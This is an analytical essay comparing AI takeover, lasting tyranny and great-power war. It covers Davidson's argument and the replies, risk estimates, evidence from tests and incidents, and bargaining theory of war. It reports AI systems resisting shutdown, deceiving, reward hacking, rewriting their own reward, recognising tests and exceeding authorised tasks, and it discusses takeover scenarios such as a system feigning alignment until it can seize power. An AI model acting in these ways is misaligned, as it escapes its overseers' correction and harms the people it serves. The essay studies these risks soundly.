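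### What people would lose in an AI takeover

An AI takeover need not cause extinction. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several losses. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over how civilisation develops. This last loss makes extinction more likely, because beings who care whether humanity survives would no longer make the decisions.

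A human dictatorship would dominate nearly everyone and might incapacitate many of them. It would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because at least one human would still be shaping events. Bales does not judge how bad each loss would be, though he says it matters whether AI takes power from a cruel dictator or from a democracy. He concludes that the most radical losses require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

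### Davidson's case that a human ruler might be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson questions whether it is better for a human than an AI to hold all that power. Davidson, who also co-wrote the analysis of a single Western AGI project, published the note in January and updated it in May.

Davidson first argues that the average person falls far short of their own moral standards, whereas current AI systems are mostly patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to which behaviour was rewarded. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour that nobody notices. Developers spend much of an AI system's training rewarding good behaviour, and can monitor its actions far more closely than a society can monitor its members. The January version said that developers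 only ever reward AI systems for being nice and helpful. The May version says "appearing nice and helpful", which is more accurate because developers can reward only what they observe. Davidson concedes that once AI systems become superhuman, developers may increasingly reward them for successful trickery.

Davidson compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, rather than the average of each, because average people do not take over the world and a well-behaved AI system would not either. He first imagines a threshold, where only those with bad enough values try. Considering only this group worsens the estimate for AI systems more than the estimate for people, because researchers know much less about what future AI systems will value. The possible values of AI systems therefore span a wider range, and more of that range lies far below the threshold.

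In a made-up example of how this works, each possible ruler has a score for how good the future would be under their rule, from 0 for a future without value to 100 for the best one possible. There are ten people and ten AI systems, all equally likely, and only those scoring 40 or less would seize power.

| | Scores | Average of all ten | Average of those who would seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 | 50 | 37 |
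| AI systems | 0, 20, 40, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 100 | 60 | 20 |

The AI systems do better on average than the people, but the AI systems that would seize power do much worse than the people who would. This reversal occurs because the AI systems vary more widely, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

Davidson then says that such a threshold is not quite right, because an agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over whether its goals are good or bad. An agent holds back because it respects laws and other people's rights or, if it is an AI system, because it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by humans. An AI takeover would prove that training for corrigibility had failed, but would be weaker evidence that the system's other values were bad. Suppose half of AI takeovers come from the three low-scoring systems and half from systems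 whose lack of corrigibility is unrelated to their score. The average score for AI takeovers then rises from 20 to 40, slightly above the 37 for people.

The same adjustment would lift the average for people to about 43, which would put them ahead again. Davidson therefore needs a further claim, that seizing power selects strongly for bad character in humans. He expects the people who try it to be self-obsessed, to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy), and possibly to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system with strange goals would have little reason to inflict suffering for its own sake, but a cruel ruler might, and that could make the future worse than an empty one. If one human takeover in ten produced a ruler who scores -200 and the rest still averaged 37, the overall average would fall to 13, so a small chance of extreme cruelty can outweigh everything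 else in the comparison.

Davidson partly offsets this by noting that people often do bad things as a means to an end, so a world leader with highly advanced technology and no rivals would have fewer reasons to mistreat others. Caplan's account of the twentieth century counts against this hope, because he thinks most of the brutality was unnecessary for keeping power.

Davidson also counts competence in AI's favour. Any AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart, so it would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents or failing to control a technology that lets small groups destroy civilisation. He calls this "a very big deal", but grants that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

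Davidson's main doubt is about how developers will train future systems. The case for kind AI draws on systems whose developers rewarded helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. Future systems may learn mostly from games, software tasks and AI research tasks that a program scores automatically. Such training would favour drives to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything unnecessary to the task. A system with these drives might fill the future with activity of almost no value to people. Davidson still expects some of the kinder training to survive, so he thinks such systems would waste much of the future but also create a lot of value. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

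### The replies

Davidson also posted the note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, on the forum LessWrong, where some commenters welcomed it as overdue. One reader disputed that the question was new, recalling that it had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to this reader, several researchers had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, partly for reasons Davidson gives. This is a recollection, not a published analysis, but it indicates that some people who prefer human rule had considered the alternative.

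Much of the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. In evhub's view, systems trained mainly on human text, with a little reward for good behaviour, might be easy enough to align for Davidson's conclusion to hold. But evhub expected developers to train systems more heavily to get results, which would make alignment much harder. Another reader agreed that it would be harder but thought developers could still shape a system's values by choosing its training data.

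Another critic argued that good behaviour in training reveals almost nothing about a capable system's goals. A system with worthless goals that was smart enough to understand its situation would behave perfectly until it could take over, so training would reward it exactly as much as a truly kind one. If this is right, the good behaviour of current systems doesn't support Davidson's starting point. Nearly all the AI scores in the example above should then be close to 0, and correcting for takeover makes little difference because the average was already very low.

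A related dispute was over whether AI goals would be recognisable at all. Davidson expects them to be, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn. A LessWrong commenter objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. In one case, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Someone else replied that "find rulers" is the wrong goal but still a human concept, so the example does not fully answer Davidson. The critic accepted this and relied instead on an intuition that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to express in human terms. Shared concepts are not enough for Davidson's argument, because a goal that people can understand may still be worthless to them.

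The strongest argument for preferring human rule to AI takeover is that even a tyrant's values usually include other people. Few competent humans want humanity to die out, and the same commenter argued that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, whether someone wants to be loved or to make everyone cower in fear. An opponent answered that past conquerors needed followers, but that with advanced AI, someone like Hitler could replace nearly everyone with machines he preferred, and might find AI companions more attractive than human ones. No human has ever held that much power, so we cannot tell from history which of them is right.

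One reader suggested that a dictator would care mostly about nearby people, so distant galaxies might turn out fairly well. Another thought this was obviously wrong, because many people hold strong and ugly views about how everyone should live, and a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would send machines to claim every reachable resource.

Several replies favoured human rule because it might be reversible. A human ruler can die, change their mind or have kinder children, so a bad start could still lead to a good future. Davidson answered one of these readers that the ruler would ask a superintelligence how to cement their power. The reader agreed, and accepted that the advice might include a way to become immortal, but still thought a person would be easier to influence or kill than a superintelligence. This argument depends on the earlier dispute about lock-in. Someone who doubts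 that any regime can last for millions of years has a good reason to prefer the human ruler. But if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about what AGI makes possible, much of that advantage disappears once the ruler hands power to a system with fixed goals.

Readers also disagreed about which worlds to compare. A person deciding whether to work on alignment should not compare a wonderful human future with the worst possible AI. One reader proposed comparing typical human-controlled futures with typical AI-controlled ones, and was unsure that even control by the US government would be good. Another narrowed the comparison to worlds where researchers only just solve alignment and worlds where they only just fail. A nearly aligned AI system would be more likely to retain some human values than one produced by a complete failure, so this comparison makes AI control look better.

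### Is an AI-enabled coup worse than the alternative?

The comparison so far assumes that someone takes over, but before a coup happens, the alternative to it also includes futures where power stays dispersed. The argument that coups are worse than this alternative has three parts. The first concerns the sort of people who become dictators. The second is that a dictator would shut down the public debate through which societies correct their moral mistakes. The third is that a dictator would leave nobody to trade with, whereas in a world with many powerful groups, a minority with better moral views could bargain for some of what it values.

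Each of these points has a counterargument. Seizing power with AI might take less political ruthlessness and more technical foresight than earlier coups, so the winners might be less cruel than past dictators. AI systems skilled at persuasion could ruin public debate even without a dictator. A wise ruler could use AI to create new ways of examining their own values. This last counterargument is the weakest, because nothing would force the ruler to do so, and a selfish ruler would have little reason to.

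The comparison can even make a coup look good. Suppose a human takeover loses 10 per cent of the future's value, an AI takeover loses all of it, and a successful coup removes any further risk of AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. Such a coup would then be better than no coup whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a coup removes the risk of AI takeover. Suppose instead that a coup only reduces that risk from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. Without a coup, the expected loss is 20 per cent of the future's value. With a coup, it is 15 per cent from AI takeover plus 10 per cent of the remaining 85 per cent, or 23.5 per cent in all, so the coup now makes things worse.

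A coup might reduce the risk of AI takeover only a little, or even increase it. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily ask other people to check those systems, since most people would oppose the plot. A coup in one country also might not end the international AI race. And if AI systems did hand power to the plotter as instructed, that would suggest alignment was going well, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which neither people nor AI systems took over. However, a world careless enough to allow a coup may have been careless about alignment too.

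It can also be hard to tell a human takeover from an AI takeover. After a coup, misaligned AI systems might keep the human leader in place because a familiar leader is useful in international politics. The leader would believe they were in charge until the systems no longer needed them. If this counts as a human takeover, the harm expected from human takeovers has to include the risk of a later AI takeover.

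## How likely is each danger?

A less terrible outcome may still deserve more attention if it is much more likely. However, two nuclear-armed great powers have never fought an all-out war, no regime has ever ruled the whole world, and no AI system has ever seized control of it. Estimates of probability therefore rest on judgement rather than counts of past cases, and those for an AI catastrophe range from about 0.1 per cent to over 90 per cent. Most forecasts of war cover only the next ten years, and hardly anyone has published an estimate for permanent world authoritarianism.

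### Estimates from 2008 to 2023

In his 2008 chapter on the totalitarian threat, Bryan Caplan gave a rare numerical estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are one economist's guesses, and a regime that lasts a thousand years need not last forever. For someone considering a plan that would unite the world, though, the relevant figure is 25 per cent.

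In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with a risk of 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The nuclear figure covers only wars that would themselves end humanity's prospects. Ord also guessed that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 per cent, roughly seventeen times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the danger he saw in great-power war came from what it might lead to.

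In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, slower losses of control, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The 75 respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. Because they assigned meaningful probability to war and misuse, an estimate of "AI risk" may include much more than the risk of AI takeover.

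The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Their estimates for two of the causes were:

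| Extinction by 2100 from | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But both groups thought it was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, whereas Ord thought existential catastrophe was a hundred times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. The ratio between the two risks may matter more than the absolute numbers to someone dividing effort between them. The experts' ratio is rough because different experts estimated the AI and nuclear risks.

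Both groups had flaws as judges. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out. The superforecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in 2025. This mistake is a reason to trust their low estimate of the danger from AI less, although people can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

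The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reached 2,778 authors in 2023. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, raised by some very high answers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

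### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 by its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or about 800 million people today. It asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

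| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single estimate requires a view on how fast AI will progress. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 30 per cent chance and the slow one 70 per cent would estimate 4.4 per cent by 2100.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) obtained far higher figures for 2030 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. Assuming that governments and companies took no extra measures, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from the centralisation of power, and about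 17 per cent from misaligned AI. But the study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, a financial loss of 100 billion dollars (only about a thousandth of the world's annual output), or comparable damage to society.

Some people give much higher numbers for much worse outcomes. MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute's research leaders would put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively soon. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent for extinction without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, according to *An International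 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the 2023 survey question to 241 models. Since the models learned from human writing, including this debate, their answers add little independent evidence.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

These figures mostly answer different questions, as a few of the AI estimates show.

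| Who | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | 5% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if AI progresses rapidly | 10% |
| Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar harm, from misaligned AI | By 2030, with no extra measures | About 17% |
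| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction | No aggressive policy response | Over 90% |

None of these outcomes is quite the same as AI takeover, which need not cause extinction. It is unclear whether "disempowerment of the human species" in the 2023 question includes a permanent dictatorship that a human runs with AI.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the participants most concerned about AI gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. The organisers counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This definition excludes most permanent dictatorships and any AI takeover that leaves a booming economy and many surviving humans, so a participant could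 have given a low number while fearing both.

The conditions attached to an estimate can matter as much as the definitions. Suppose someone agrees with MIRI that the risk is 90 per cent without a strong policy response, but thinks there is an even chance of a response that would cut it to 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is 50 per cent, which might look like a sharp disagreement with MIRI about the technology even though they disagree only about politics.

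How a question is asked also changes the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had yet tested this. Wording does affect experts' answers to other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, two descriptions of AI that can do human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Reports can also misdescribe a question, as the institute's *Introducing LEAP* did with one that asked people to predict other people's answers. The institute corrected it after readers objected.

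Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend.

Even if forecasters were asked perfect questions, we would still have to decide whose answers to believe. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk look reliable, partly because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long periods. Averaging many forecasts does not help much if they all share the same mistake.

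### Counting the same disaster twice

Estimates for the three dangers also overlap, because one can lead to another. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. Some experts said they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI, because it was becoming so involved in every kind. On that view, a nuclear war that begins with an AI system's false alarm counts as both an AI catastrophe and a war.

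In a made-up example, imagine 1,000 equally likely ways the century could go. A great-power war happens in 100 of them.

| | Permanent world regime | AI takeover | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| No great-power war | 30 | 70 | 800 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 870 | 1,000 |

Three forecasters, each asked about one danger, would correctly answer 10 per cent for war, 5 per cent for a permanent regime and 8 per cent for AI takeover. These add up to 23 per cent, but at least one of the dangers occurs in only 200 futures, or 20 per cent. The sum is higher because it double-counts the 3 per cent of futures in which a war leads to one of the permanent outcomes.

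The double counting is worse for someone who cares mainly about permanent losses. Permanent outcomes occur in 130 futures, and 30 of those follow a war. A strategist who counts these 30 once under war and again under tyranny or AI takeover gets a total of 160.

Preventing every war would not save all 30 either. If those 100 futures then went like the other 900, about 11 of them would still end in a permanent regime or an AI takeover, so preventing war would save about 19. The long-term case for preventing war depends on this number, and no survey has included a question about it.

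A strategist also cannot treat the dangers as independent and multiply their probabilities. If an AI race raises the risks of both war and AI takeover, as Rendall and colleagues argue, a world that suffers one is more likely than average to suffer the other.

### What tests and incidents show about AI takeover

The evidence on AI takeover is better in one respect than the evidence on the other two dangers, because researchers can test existing AI systems for the behaviour a takeover would need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reviews 19 such studies of eight properties that appear in accounts of how AI systems might escape human control. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property fully,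 and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties: strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion, acting independently on plans, pursuing unintended goals outside training, and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it. They called the evidence on self-replication "speculative" because two studies had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

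Uuk and colleagues call a property "weakly plausible" when the evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. They decline to turn the phrase into a probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". For example, one team placed 16 leading models in staged crises where they faced being shut down, and some acted to protect themselves. But the scenarios left a harmful act as the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so some models may have been playing the role that the story seemed to require. In another study, models that had practised exploiting easy flaws went on to rewrite their own reward less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training did not stop this completely.

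The review by Uuk and colleagues may overstate the danger, because they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. It may also understate the danger, because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. Nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous abilities in realistic conditions, so strong evidence may never be available before a disaster.

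The rating for situational awareness already looks out of date. The strongest study behind it tested models from 2025, and Uuk and colleagues say that more generous scoring could reverse the rating. The rating also conflicts with the report by Rendall and colleagues that leading systems frequently recognise tests. Such recognition could make the other results look too reassuring as well.

Events in 2026 added evidence about newer systems. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face happened outside any laboratory, which partly answers the worry that misbehaviour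 appears only in artificial settings.

This evidence best supports the claim that a leading developer can try to align a system and fail. It is much less informative about whether a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. OpenAI's response is also mixed evidence about people's ability to respond, because the company found the problem and gave up a planned release, but tests can't show how many problems they miss.

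How much such an event should change someone's estimate of the chance of AI takeover depends on how much more likely they think the event is in a world heading for takeover than in a safe one. Suppose they start at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If they think the event is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If they think developers are equally likely to find and shelve a few bad models in either world, their estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Two people can therefore accept all the reported facts about GPT-6.1 Astra and reasonably draw different conclusions.

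### How thin the evidence is on war and world authoritarianism

Many forecasts of great-power war report something other than a probability. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, describe a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected another world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. This is the share of people who expected a war, not the chance of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 per cent, none would have expected a war, and the figure would have been zero. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) adds that the respondents came from the council's own network, so they may not be typical of experts elsewhere.

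Only 22 per cent expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon in the same ten years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have expected a world war without nuclear weapons, which would be terrible but very different from a war that could end civilisation. A year earlier, 48 per cent had expected nuclear use. Such a large change in one year suggests that respondents were partly reacting to the news, though the danger may also have fallen.

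Forecasts over shorter periods can give much lower probabilities. In December 2025 the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 70 per cent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. A constant 1 per cent chance every six months compounds to about 18 per cent over ten years, so the different periods explain some of the gap. The rest may be because forecasters expect the danger to grow, or because the 70 per cent is a share of respondents rather than a probability.

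History only loosely limits estimates of the risk of great-power war. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council counts no such wars in the past eighty years, but even if the risk had been 3.7 per cent every year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding one for that long. At that rate, the chance of a war in the next ten years would be about 31 per cent. The record is also compatible with a tiny risk, and advanced AI might change the risk anyway.

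The available forecasts on authoritarianism concern steps much smaller than a permanent world regime. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. The median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 44 per cent of respondents expected the current decline of democracy to deepen into a "democratic depression" within ten years. The 18 per cent that Saeri and colleagues report for the centralisation of power covers unfair distribution of wealth as well as political control.

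More dictatorships would not necessarily make a world regime more likely. Four authoritarian great powers could still arm against one another, and each would then face foreign rivals of the kind that have brought down past regimes. A permanent world regime would also require someone to gain a decisive lead over the other powers, force them to submit, and then solve the problems that ended earlier dictatorships.

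No one has good data on any of these steps, and small differences in judgement greatly change the overall estimate. If each of four steps has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is about 6 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is under 1 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent is still the closest thing to a direct estimate, but he made it before modern AI and it covers a thousand years. The shortage of forecasts is not evidence that the risk is low.

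### Why people disagree

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the claims on which each pair conflicted. Of the basic conflicts, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement, about 40 per cent concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values.

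The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that a single failure could be final.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people do not always state their real reasons. They often leave their values unstated, so the AI models had to infer many of them. Still, the institute's adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion after opponents spent months discussing the question directly. The finding also fits the earlier dispute over whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI one, much of which depended on how hard alignment is. But the finding may not extend to a comparison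 of all three dangers, because people who agree on every probability could still hold different values and so disagree about whether a long tyranny is worse than a war that kills billions.

Temperament may also affect these estimates. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may have noticed real connections between the risks, or they may have been more pessimistic about everything. If they were just more pessimistic, their ranking of the dangers by likelihood may be more useful than their individual numbers.

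The tournament participants most and least worried about AI disagreed widely about extinction by 2100 but gave similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future. If both groups expect much the same events over the next few years, those events will do little to show which group is right about the rest of the century. This gives some reason to doubt that disagreements about forecasts will shrink as evidence accumulates, as Koçak and colleagues hope.

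## Could the pursuit of advanced AI start a major war?

The likelihood of a great-power war is hard to forecast, but political scientists have studied in detail how wars start. Most disputes between states end in a deal because fighting does both sides so much damage. A deal can become impossible when one state expects its rival to grow much stronger very soon, and a race to build advanced AI could create that expectation.

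### Why states fight when they could make a deal

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning a disputed territory, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Each can then expect 40 per cent of the value from a war, so both would prefer an even split. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would ever miss such a deal. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while others suffer the harm, although he thought the latter were very important in practice. That left three possible causes.

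One possible cause of war is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating them. The rival therefore has reason to doubt even an honest warning, and may defy it.

A commitment problem could also lead to war. Both sides may prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no world government exists to enforce it.

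The third is an indivisible prize, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with something else. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these cases are commitment problems too. Two princes would both be better off drawing lots for the throne than fighting for it, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

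### Why a fast shift in power is dangerous

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise moderation so that nobody attacks it while it is weak, but both sides know it will have every reason to ask for more once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. When the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, for example, nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade America, but control of more of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great leverage.

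An invented example shows how this can rule out peace. Two states are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a stream of income. If they fight now, each wins with probability 0.5. One of them will soon finish a powerful AI system that raises its chance to 0.9. A tenth of the prize's value comes before this shift, and a war costs each side a tenth of whatever is still at stake. The falling state can compare war and peace as follows:

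- If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40.
- If it keeps the peace, the most it can get before the shift is everything, which is worth 0.10.
- After the shift, its rival could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the remainder by fighting, and so would never settle for less. That leaves the falling state at most 0.2 of the remaining 0.9, or 0.18.
- Peace is therefore worth at most 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28.

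The falling state does better by attacking, although a lasting even split would give each side 0.50. Its rival might sincerely offer that split today, but nothing would force the rival to honor it later.

If war instead costs each side 0.4, fighting now is worth only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 to the falling state. After the shift, the rival could expect only 0.5 of the remainder from a war, so the falling state might keep as much as 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With the 0.10 from before the shift, peace is worth up to 0.55. In this example, a peaceful deal becomes possible once the cost exceeds about 0.16. In the real world, the threat of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war.

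| Change to the example | War now | Best possible peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| The rival's chance rises only to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Half of the value comes before the shift | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| War costs each side 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The middle rows show why the shift has to be both large and near. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift. The danger would be smaller if armies and economies needed many years to absorb advanced AI.

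War could still break out where peace is possible, because the last column assumes that the rising state concedes as much as it ever would. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms, and after the shift it leaves the falling state only what that state could get by fighting, which here is nothing. Peace is then worth at most 0.10 to the falling state, so even at a cost of 0.4 it would be indifferent between peace and war. Fearon points out that the falling state would not need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsher demands. A nuclear force that would survive the shift gives it something close to that commitment.

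The rising state can also help by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. For instance, it could share its AI or develop it more slowly. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might help states monitor arms control and make binding commitments. If this help came early enough, it would weaken the cause of war that AI had created.

### Could AI remove the threat of retaliation?

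Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. He explains why he doubts that AI could neutralise a well-prepared state's nuclear weapons through a surprise attack or a perfect defence.

A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender could add decoys, randomise its movements, and disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,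 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also cites such disconnection as a reason to think even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and bombs do not have to arrive by missile. Traffickers smuggle huge amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

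If Fearon is right, even an enormous lead in AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks it is impossible to plan policy around unlimited powers. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They suggest that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail. The practical obstacles Fearon describes also matter more for the less capable systems that would come first.

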